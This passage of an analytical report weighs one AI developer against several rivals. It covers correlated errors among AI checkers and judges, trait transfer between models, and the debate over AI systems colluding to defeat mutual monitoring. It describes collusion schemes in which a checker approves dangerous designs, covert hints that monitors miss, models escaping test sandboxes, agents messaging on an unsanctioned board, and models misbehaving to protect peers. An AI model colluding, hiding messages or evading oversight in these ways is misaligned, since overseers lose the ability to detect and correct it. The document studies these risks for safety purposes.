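Similarity might also help. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that a system facing a near copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both do better if both cooperate. In Bach or Stravinsky, it depends on what the copies have in common. Two systems that both choose the outcome with the highest combined payoff will meet at the Bach concert, but two that both insist on their own favourite will always go to different concerts. A common origin also doesn't make the systems compatible with those of a foreign developer.

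### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building AGI first, provided the project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

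The clause's stated purpose is to prevent a late race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise presents it as a way to advance safety instead of racing. In the concert game, this is like promising to go wherever the leader goes, which should avoid a mismatch if everyone agrees who is leading. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to qualify. The clause also gives no way to choose between two qualifying rivals, and it doesn't require rivals to accept OpenAI's help or to assist OpenAI in return.

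The trigger has become harder to apply as the meaning of AGI has grown less clear. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. OpenAI's launch materials did not explain how the model met the charter's definition. If OpenAI believes it has already built AGI, it could argue that no rival can get there first.

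OpenAI appears never to have used the clause. The closest event was in November 2023, after its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023) reported that the board approached Anthropic about a merger. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Secretly Tried to Merge With Anthropic* adds that the board offered to make Amodei chief executive of the combined company, and that he declined. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed excitement about the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The board's urgent need for a new chief executive is enough to explain the offer without the clause.

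The charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statements are less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles and does not repeat the promise to stop competing. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI (2026) said in June that these principles guide its work.

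A merger of the leading developers has remained under discussion. In October 2026, Altman told employees about three possible ways to develop superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), the options were an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main AI labs, and one company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the regulator and opposed control by one company. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for others to agree, which is in tension with a promise to help a rival win.

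The companies' actions since then fit Torges's expectation that developers would rather agree on standards than merge. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading American companies are creating a body to govern themselves. Huxiu expects OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to launch it by early 2027, though the companies still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards and defends commercial competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power. Such standards would prevent the conflicts Torges describes only if they also covered how the companies' systems bargain with one another.

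## Experiments on shared errors in AI systems

AI systems that bargain well with one another may still share a flaw, which none of them can then correct in the others. Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems make on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Systems from one developer probably have more correlated errors than systems from competing developers. Researchers can measure the difference, and they measured shared errors in ordinary software long before language models existed.

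### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference version.

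Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

In a preliminary analysis, every fault that the students' programs shared appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not think the instructions had caused the shared faults.

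In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

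Most of the agents come from different companies, so the results allow a rough comparison between one developer and several. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same cases (34 of 52). Pairs from different agents did so less often, but still 55% of the time (87 of 158). Using another company's agent therefore seems to help, but all these pairs come from only 21 programs, so the difference could easily be smaller or larger in another experiment.

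Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group.

### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors on a much larger scale. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the correlation between the models' departures from human ratings.

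| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or ratings per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 13% | 33% | – |
| Actual agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | – |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 in correlation |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 in correlation |

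The last row adds up the paper's estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, this combined effect is about six times as large as the effect of sharing a company, so two strong models from rival companies would be more alike in their errors than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company has a slightly larger effect than accuracy, and sharing a base architecture (the model's underlying design) adds another 7.6 points. For résumés, the effect of sharing a company is too small to distinguish from zero.

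Some of this agreement may not come from a shared flaw. If one wrong answer is nearly right, good models will tend to choose it even if they have little else in common. But models from different companies can also be more closely related than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

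They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers all used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the employers' choices had been independent, only 0.3% would have got none, since 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. Some applicants may have suited none of the jobs, which would explain part of the gap. The share without an interview was somewhat higher when all the employers used models from one company, but it was also higher when they used recent models from several companies. Both increases were small compared with the increase when every employer used the same model.

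Whether rivals' systems are becoming more alike is the subject of Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the paper measures agreement beyond that level:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option, given the probability that each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are as accurate as the pair being compared. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the models being compared have that accuracy but agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

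Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The rise was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

These results come from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and the trend may not continue. If it does, it creates a problem for a capability balance between the strongest systems, because their mistakes overlap most, even when competing developers build them.

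Similarity also makes models worse at checking one another. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model acting as judge marked a wrong answer as right if it made the same mistake, which especially inflated the scores of weaker models from its own company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models and found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model, made by Meta, right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

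### What extra checkers are worth

A simple formula gives the cost of correlated errors. Suppose that n checkers each give a score with the same amount of random error, and that any two checkers' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging the scores reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of what it is for one checker. Averaging m independent checkers would reduce it to 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that the n are worth:

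m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.6, five checkers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones (5/3.4). Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is about 1.67.

The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that every pair of checkers is equally correlated and that someone averages their scores, whereas in a safety check one alarm may be enough. Suppose that each of five checkers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they are independent, all five miss the same action once in 100,000 times. Now suppose that 60% of the time a common cause makes them all notice or all miss the action, and that they are otherwise independent. The correlation is again 0.6, but all five now miss the same action 6% of the time. One and a half independent checkers would miss about 3%, so the formula is too optimistic in this case.

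In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. By a rough estimate, ten people would be worth between four and six independent judges on the same kinds of task.

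A much larger panel, of 32 models, did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that it was worth about two independent votes on right-or-wrong errors. Other measures, which account for how far the panel's answers differ from the spread of human opinion, gave figures between 2.3 and 6.5.

### One developer's models and several developers'

Few experiments directly compare the correlation of errors among one developer's systems with the correlation between different developers' systems. The table lists three that do, along with what five checkers of each kind would be worth according to the formula.

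| Study and task | Correlation, same developer | Correlation, different developers | Five from one developer | Five from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026): labels for products sold online | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026): assumptions for statistical analysis | 0.99 | 0.96–0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

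Using checkers from five developers instead of one therefore adds the equivalent of between almost zero and half an independent checker. The gap in *SynthAVE* may be larger partly because its 21 judges varied in their prompts as well as their models. The last row comes from only three models, two by Google and one by Anthropic, on a very narrow task.

In Kohli's data, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than either pair from the same company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities and did not establish whether models from the same family made more similar errors. The correlation between different models was 0.59. For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found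 an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Other experiments found much less overlap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions. Most of them erred in very similar ways, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. The same two brands were the most similar pair in Kohli's experiment, so a pair that is nearly independent on one task may not be on another. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) studied four models' translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. For 132 of the 150 passages with at least one major error, only one of the translations that the researchers judged had such an error. However, they judged fewer than half of the translations of these passages, so the true overlap could be greater.

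Results for computer code fall in between. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model wrote every program in a group, the share fell below 30%. Using a single model is a more extreme case than using several models from one developer.

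### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also come to share a flaw if one (the student) learns from text that another (the teacher) wrote. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no obvious connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), they found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the general model from which a developer makes more specialised ones.

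*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers evidence on why a shared base matters. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes it towards a trait, such as a liking for some animal. In two variants of the open model OLMo 3, each variant's direction made the other's trait-influenced text easier to predict, even when that text was only numbers. This did not hold across different model families.

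Later experiments cast doubt on whether a shared base is necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained two student models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but smaller runs showed the same gap. The paper also cites work in which traits passed more readily between families through ordinary language than through numbers.

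The effect can be stronger for other traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was a different model and removed every mention of the false name from its output. After training on this output, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked the false identity first, and this happened with all five identities they tried. The researchers warn developers not to rely on differences between models as a safeguard.

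A dangerous trait would be just as hard for a developer to spot in lists of numbers as a harmless liking for cats. The risk is greatest for a single developer that builds all its systems from one base model and lets them write training data for one another. Competitors face a weaker form of it when they train on text that a rival's model wrote or rated. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset of rated answers, takes its ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.71 on this dataset, compared with 0.49 on two datasets that people had rated. The paper attributes the difference to judges trained on similar standards converging on similar scores. Rivals may therefore learn from one another's outputs as well as from much the same public text, which would make them less diverse than their number suggests.

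### Why rivals might build nearly the same system

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar whether one developer built them or many. He reasoned that training such a system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies or lightly adapted versions. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a competing system. The few that do compete, perhaps for national security, will copy the method that has already worked rather than risk an expensive failure. Developers will also use early systems to help build later ones, so the later systems will tend to keep the strengths and flaws of the early ones.

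If this is correct, aligned and misaligned systems would rarely coexist, so people could not count on a few aligned systems to help them against the rest. The alignment of the first advanced system would matter enormously, because a failure in it would probably recur in all the others.

The argument is weaker if later training strongly affects what a system pursues. Developers might all use the same algorithm but adapt their systems with very different data. Hubinger answered that adapting a general system to a task mostly changes which task it does, not whether it is really trying to do what its users want. An early failure might also lead developers to change their methods, but Hubinger expected many organisations to keep copying a method even after others had shown that it had safety problems.

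Events since 2020 support some of this. Many companies buy access to models instead of training their own, but several still compete at the frontier, and their systems' errors are correlated but not identical. The measurements also cover knowledge and reasoning more than goals. Whether two models choose the same wrong answers in an exam doesn't establish whether they share a hidden aim. Similar totals in safety tests can also be misleading. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 left their test sandbox about equally often, but not necessarily in the same scenarios.

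### Varying systems on purpose

A single developer could plan for variety among its systems, while competitors get whatever variety their separate decisions happen to produce. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers study how components fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently.

Small changes will probably not be enough to prevent shared errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers worked would do little to reduce shared failures. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, but the nine judges were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the figure was slightly lower, at 1.9. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of model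 mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

Using two formal languages instead of one can slightly reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write precise statements of what a program should do, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. When both statements were wrong, they contained the same mistake 25% of the time with one language and 22% with two. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

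Choosing systems for their differences worked better. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. They removed models ranked in the top six for accuracy and added models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised one measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy. A developer could do the same with its own models, but weaker systems that improve a vote might not be able to resist a stronger one. Choosing systems for variety could therefore make their capabilities less balanced.

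To keep both, the developer would have to train several strong systems from different base models, with different data and methods. By the *SynthAVE* figures, it would have to reduce the correlation between its systems from 0.53 to 0.34 to match separate developers. No one tried this in these experiments. It would be expensive, and the developer could not use its best methods on some of the systems.

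A single developer has a clearer advantage once someone finds a flaw. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, someone who owned all 48 programs and found the circle mistake in one could have checked the others for it the same day. Competing developers might not hear of a rival's flaw, or might not admit that they shared it. But if a single developer applied the same faulty repair to all its systems, they would share a new flaw. The developer would do better to repair one system first and use the others to test the result.

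## The dispute over whether AI systems would restrain or join one another

Two AI systems may miss the same error by accident because their training was similar, but they could also let it pass on purpose. Collusion is cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people relying on them to check one another. It would make a balance of capability ineffective as a safeguard, no matter how evenly matched the systems were.

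### Checks and balances, or a coalition without people

The most hopeful view is in *Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, which Duettmann (2024) later updated. Its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, compares future AI systems to the branches of the US government. To prevent tyranny, the Constitution gave officials only the power their jobs required and set institutions against one another, even though this made government slower. Many AI systems with different goals could check one another in a similar way. A system that is a small player among many has a reason to defend the common rules, because it needs the others' services to achieve its goals. This reason disappears if one player grows almost as large as all the rest combined.

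The comparison to branches of government fits several developers better than one, because a company that trained every system would be a little like a president who also appointed Congress and the courts.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a balance of capability between AI systems would protect people. If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he expects they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. To cooperate safely, each party must know whether the others will keep their word. Superintelligences might find this out by reasoning about one another's code, which people could not do reliably.

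In Yudkowsky's example, two AI systems have secret goals. One designs microscopic machines for its developer and aims to fill the universe with staples. The other, which checks the designs, aims to fill it with paperclips. Without needing to know the checker's goal, the designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it may achieve more of its goal by approving the design than by reporting it.

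Torges worried that AI systems might fail to reach agreements with one another, but their agreements could also be dangerous. An ability to make binding promises could prevent a war between AI systems and also help them act together against people. Foresight Institute acknowledges this risk and warns that AI systems might cooperate better than humans do. The argument doesn't depend on having several developers. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* also applies it to a leading lab that creates several AGIs at once as a safety strategy.

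The third position is that the likelihood of collusion depends on conditions that designers can change. Drexler made this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler would give AI systems separate jobs instead of building independent agents with broad powers. Some systems would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would monitor the work. This arrangement could produce trustworthy answers even if no single system was trustworthy.

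Drexler's claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's. It concerns systems that answer questions, and assumes developers can control what information those systems receive. Yudkowsky mostly describes superintelligences that already understand their situation and one another. Both could be right, Drexler about systems inside a well-designed organisation and Yudkowsky about systems that have escaped its limits.

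### Drexler's conditions, with one developer and with several

Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion, and the opposite of each tends to disrupt it. He does not compare one developer with several, so the last two columns of the table are a new application of the list.

| Collusion is harder when | One developer | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Can add systems cheaply, but copies may all decide alike | Add systems independently, though nobody controls the total |
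| One defector is enough to ruin it | Can let any one critic stop a plan | Can expose one another's systems, if they get to see the plan |
| The systems are diverse | Can vary roles and objectives, but data, methods and staff overlap | Supply different histories, though they copy one another |
| Communication is limited | Can restrict channels on its own computers | Cannot control how their systems meet |
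| Decisions are one-off and hard to observe | Can give each task to a fixed model with no memory of earlier ones | Would need a common rule, since customers let agents run for long periods |
| The systems do not know these circumstances | Can withhold facts about the other systems, but each can learn from its own design | Keep trade secrets from one another, but advertise their products |

The first three conditions affect one another. Suppose that ten systems each have an 80% chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently and a single refusal is enough to stop it, the plot succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If they are copies that always decide alike, it succeeds 80% of the time, and adding more copies does not lower that chance. But if any five of the ten are enough, a plot among independent systems succeeds more than 99% of the time, which is worse than the 80% for copies.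 Diversity therefore helps most when the developer has made sure that one honest critic can stop the plot. On Yudkowsky's argument, each system's chance of joining would be higher than 80% if it could verify that the others were committed, because it would have much less reason to refuse.

A single developer has its clearest advantage in the last three conditions, because it decides how its systems are connected and what they remember. Competitors could agree on similar limits, but a customer might connect one company's agent to another's. However, a developer's control over communication depends on its security. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in 2026.

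Drexler believes these safeguards are practical because developers have other reasons to want them. For example, diverse critics catch more errors, and fixed models give more stable results. But some of the safeguards would cost money or make products less useful. An agent that remembers earlier work and talks freely to other agents is often more valuable to customers. A developer will probably accept these drawbacks only if it takes the risk of collusion seriously, and accepting them is harder for a company in a close race than for one without rivals.

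A single developer could also make its systems less alike by training them towards opposed goals, but it would be choosing both the systems that make proposals and their critics. Even if this training prevented the systems from colluding, it would not restrain the developer, and Drexler himself warns that the people who deploy AI may be irresponsible or malicious.

### How far apart the two sides are

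The hopeful view and Yudkowsky's may apply to different levels of capability. A constitution works partly because politicians find it hard to conspire in secret. AI systems may find this easier, since they might exchange parts of their internal representations directly instead of putting thoughts into words, and could negotiate in seconds what would take people weeks. An arrangement that restrains politicians might therefore restrain AI systems much less.

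The deals in Yudkowsky's example, however, may be out of reach for a while. A system's goals may not exist as a formula that another system could inspect, and a system could lie about which code it is running. Evolution also selected people heavily for understanding other people, while developers may put much less effort into training AI systems to understand one another. For a period, AI systems could be extremely useful but still rather bad at making secret agreements. Nobody knows how long that period would last, but Drexler's conditions would matter most during it, and people could use the time to look for a more permanent solution with AI's help.

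The two sides also imagine different degrees of inequality. Foresight Institute is mainly concerned with inequality in human societies, where weaker parties usually have something to trade. With Yudkowsky's superintelligences, people would be closer to the position of the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's comparison, and voluntary exchange might not protect the weaker party. For example, if a huge population of AI systems gave off enough waste heat to warm the planet, it might not be clear under rules about consent whether they had wronged anyone.

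### Whether models favour their own family

Experiments can test one of Drexler's conditions, similarity, on current models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, and showed each model the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the models were told nothing about who the others were, they abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The table shows the rates when they were told who the others were.

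| How the groups differed | Wrong answer from the model's own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |

For model families, the rise to 16.4% could be due to chance, though it becomes clear if one unusual model is left out. The fall to 6.9% is clear either way. The models distrusted another family more strongly than they favoured their own. That distrust would help a checker resist a rival company's faulty system, but the models were not checking the facts more carefully. They reacted even more strongly to a group that differed only in colour.

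Distrust can also make a good checker less effective. In another test, the model's own group gave the wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one. Averaged over the three kinds of group, models followed their own group 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. A correct objection from a rival's system could therefore make a model more likely to accept the wrong answer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects, so they may be weaker in current frontier systems, which usually reason at length.

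Labels can also split a group that is supposed to work together. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into two voting games. In one they had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes, and in the other they had to vote members out. No agent gained anything by favouring its family. The researchers scored how closely the groups that formed matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match:

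- With no family names visible, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08.
- With true names, they were between 0.24 and 0.76.
- With false names, they were between 0.18 and 0.69, measured against the false names.

Factions appeared in all 24 settings with names and in none of the 12 without names. In the cooperative tasks, showing the names lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%.

If this carried over to more powerful systems, three rival companies' systems might form three blocs, and one company's systems a single bloc. But the agents relied on the names they saw, even false ones. A single developer could therefore hide its systems' common origin or label them as members of different groups. It would have to choose where to do so, because labels that discourage collusion may also damage useful teamwork. Rival developers could hide names too, but only where they control what the agents see.

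Favouritism also depends on how group members have behaved. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group labels. The models played ten rounds of a point-sharing game and then made one-off decisions. They favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour each other. When Chen replaced the history of play with an invented one, favouritism almost vanished if the groups had treated everyone equally, and reversed if the agent's own group had favoured the other side. This happened in all fifteen models tested. Stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's.

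These results support Drexler's advice to limit what systems can observe about one another. A single developer could also show its systems a history in which members of a group report each other's faults. It is much harder to control what systems from different companies have seen.

### Copies and systems that think alike

Telling a model that it is facing itself does not reliably make it more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a game in which each of two players receives ten points a round and can put any number of them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed, so a selfish player should give nothing, but if both players give everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

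Four models played 20-round games against a different model. In some games the researchers falsely told each model that its opponent was itself, and in others they said only that it was another AI agent. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, models told they were playing themselves contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 fewer points per round than those told they were playing another AI agent. When both had instructions to be selfish, they contributed between 2.0 and 3.3 more. Selfish systems from one developer might therefore cooperate more when they recognise each other, which would be a problem for anyone relying on self-interest to keep them from joining together. But in a second study, with reworded instructions, fewer reminders and no request for reasoning, the differences in these two cases were all below 0.7 points and went in both directions.

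*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model evaluated, from several developers, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, even though no one had asked it to.

Actual similarity may help models cooperate even when they know nothing about each other's origins. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared how 23 open-weight models internally represent the same texts. They had all 276 pairs, including each model with itself, play four games that reward cooperation. In one game, one player chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the other tried to guess the word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar. More similar pairs also did better in the other three games, though they produced less original work in creative tasks.

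The link was strongest in the models' early layers, which suggests that similar models cooperate better partly because they interpret words in similar ways. This similarity could make collusion easier even between systems with no loyalty to each other. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which a model that was forbidden to reveal bad news about Microsoft hinted at it in a remark about clouds, and another model understood the hint. If similar models are better at interpreting each other's hints, they might also be better at passing messages that people miss.

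Models from the same family were usually more alike than others, which is a disadvantage for a single developer. But the least similar pair was two models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 3 family. One developer can therefore build systems that represent language very differently, and it could measure the difference before deciding which should check the other.

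## Why a developer may give its systems goals it does not hold

Systems that represent language differently may still let each other's faults pass if they all have the same goals. A developer that wants its systems to check one another might therefore give them different goals, some of which will differ from its own. Developers with rivals may have another reason to do this, which economists call strategic delegation. Rivals respond to an agent's goals, so a developer can gain by using an agent whose goals differ from its own.

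### Owners who want profit and managers who want sales

The economist John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985. Suppose a company is thinking of entering a monopolist's market. If it enters, the monopolist makes more profit by sharing the market than by fighting. If the monopolist's manager cares only about profit, he will therefore share, and the company, expecting this, enters. But if the company knows that the manager cares about market share and would fight, it stays out, and the owners keep their monopoly without having to fight.

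Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two competing firms that can both use this method. Each firm has an owner, who wants profit, and a manager, who decides how much to produce. The owner rewards the manager in proportion to

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

With α at 1, the manager simply maximises profit. With α below 1, the manager also values sales for their own sake.

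For example, let the price be 13 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, and let each unit cost 4 to make. The manager's reward then simplifies to (price − 4α) × output, so a manager with a low α behaves as if production were cheaper than it is. If the rival makes q₂ units, the manager's best output is

q₁ = (13 − 4α − q₂) / 2.

If both owners set α at 1, each manager makes 3 units, the price is 7, and each firm earns 3 × 3 = 9.

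Now suppose that one owner can choose α while the other keeps it at 1. The rival's manager makes (9 − q₁)/2 units, which is half a unit less for every extra unit that the first firm makes. The first firm's profit is therefore q₁(9 − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ is 4.5. The rival cuts its output to 2.25. The first firm earns 10.125 and the rival 5.06. The owner gets this result by setting α at 0.4375, which makes the manager act as if a unit cost only 1.75. An owner who wants only profit can therefore earn more by employing a manager who partly wants something else.

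The other owner has the same incentive. When both choose their best α, each settles on 0.55 and earns only 6.48.

| | α | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner delegates strategically | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 7 | 9 and 9 |
| One does | 0.4375 and 1 | 4.5 and 2.25 | 6.25 | 10.125 and 5.06 |
| Both do | 0.55 and 0.55 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 5.8 | 6.48 and 6.48 |

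Both owners would be better off if neither did this, but if only one went back to α = 1, that owner would earn 5.76 instead of 6.48. Customers benefit because the price falls from 7 to 5.8.

Vickers gave managers a slightly different goal. They maximise profit plus a bonus for each unit produced, according to *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011). In this example, a bonus of 1.8 per unit has the same effect as an α of 0.55.

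The incentive is strongest when there are only a few rivals. Fershtman and Judd prove that α approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. With the same demand and costs, α would be about 0.80 for ten firms and 0.98 for a hundred. A monopolist also sets α at 1, because it has no rival to influence.

### One owner of both firms

If one person owns both firms, their total profit is (9 − Q)Q, which is highest at 20.25, when total output is 4.5. Two separate owners would make a combined 18 if they did not delegate strategically and 12.96 if they did. The single owner has no reason to make either manager aggressive, because one firm's gain would come at the other's expense.

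The owner can earn a total profit of 20.25 by telling both managers to maximise joint profit, the owner's own goal. Rival owners would find this harder to copy because, as Fershtman and Judd warn, paying a manager to increase a competitor's profits might be illegal. The single owner can also base each manager's reward only on that manager's own firm, but penalise sales. With α at 1.5625, each manager acts as if a unit cost 6.25 and makes 2.25 units, and total profit is again 20.25.

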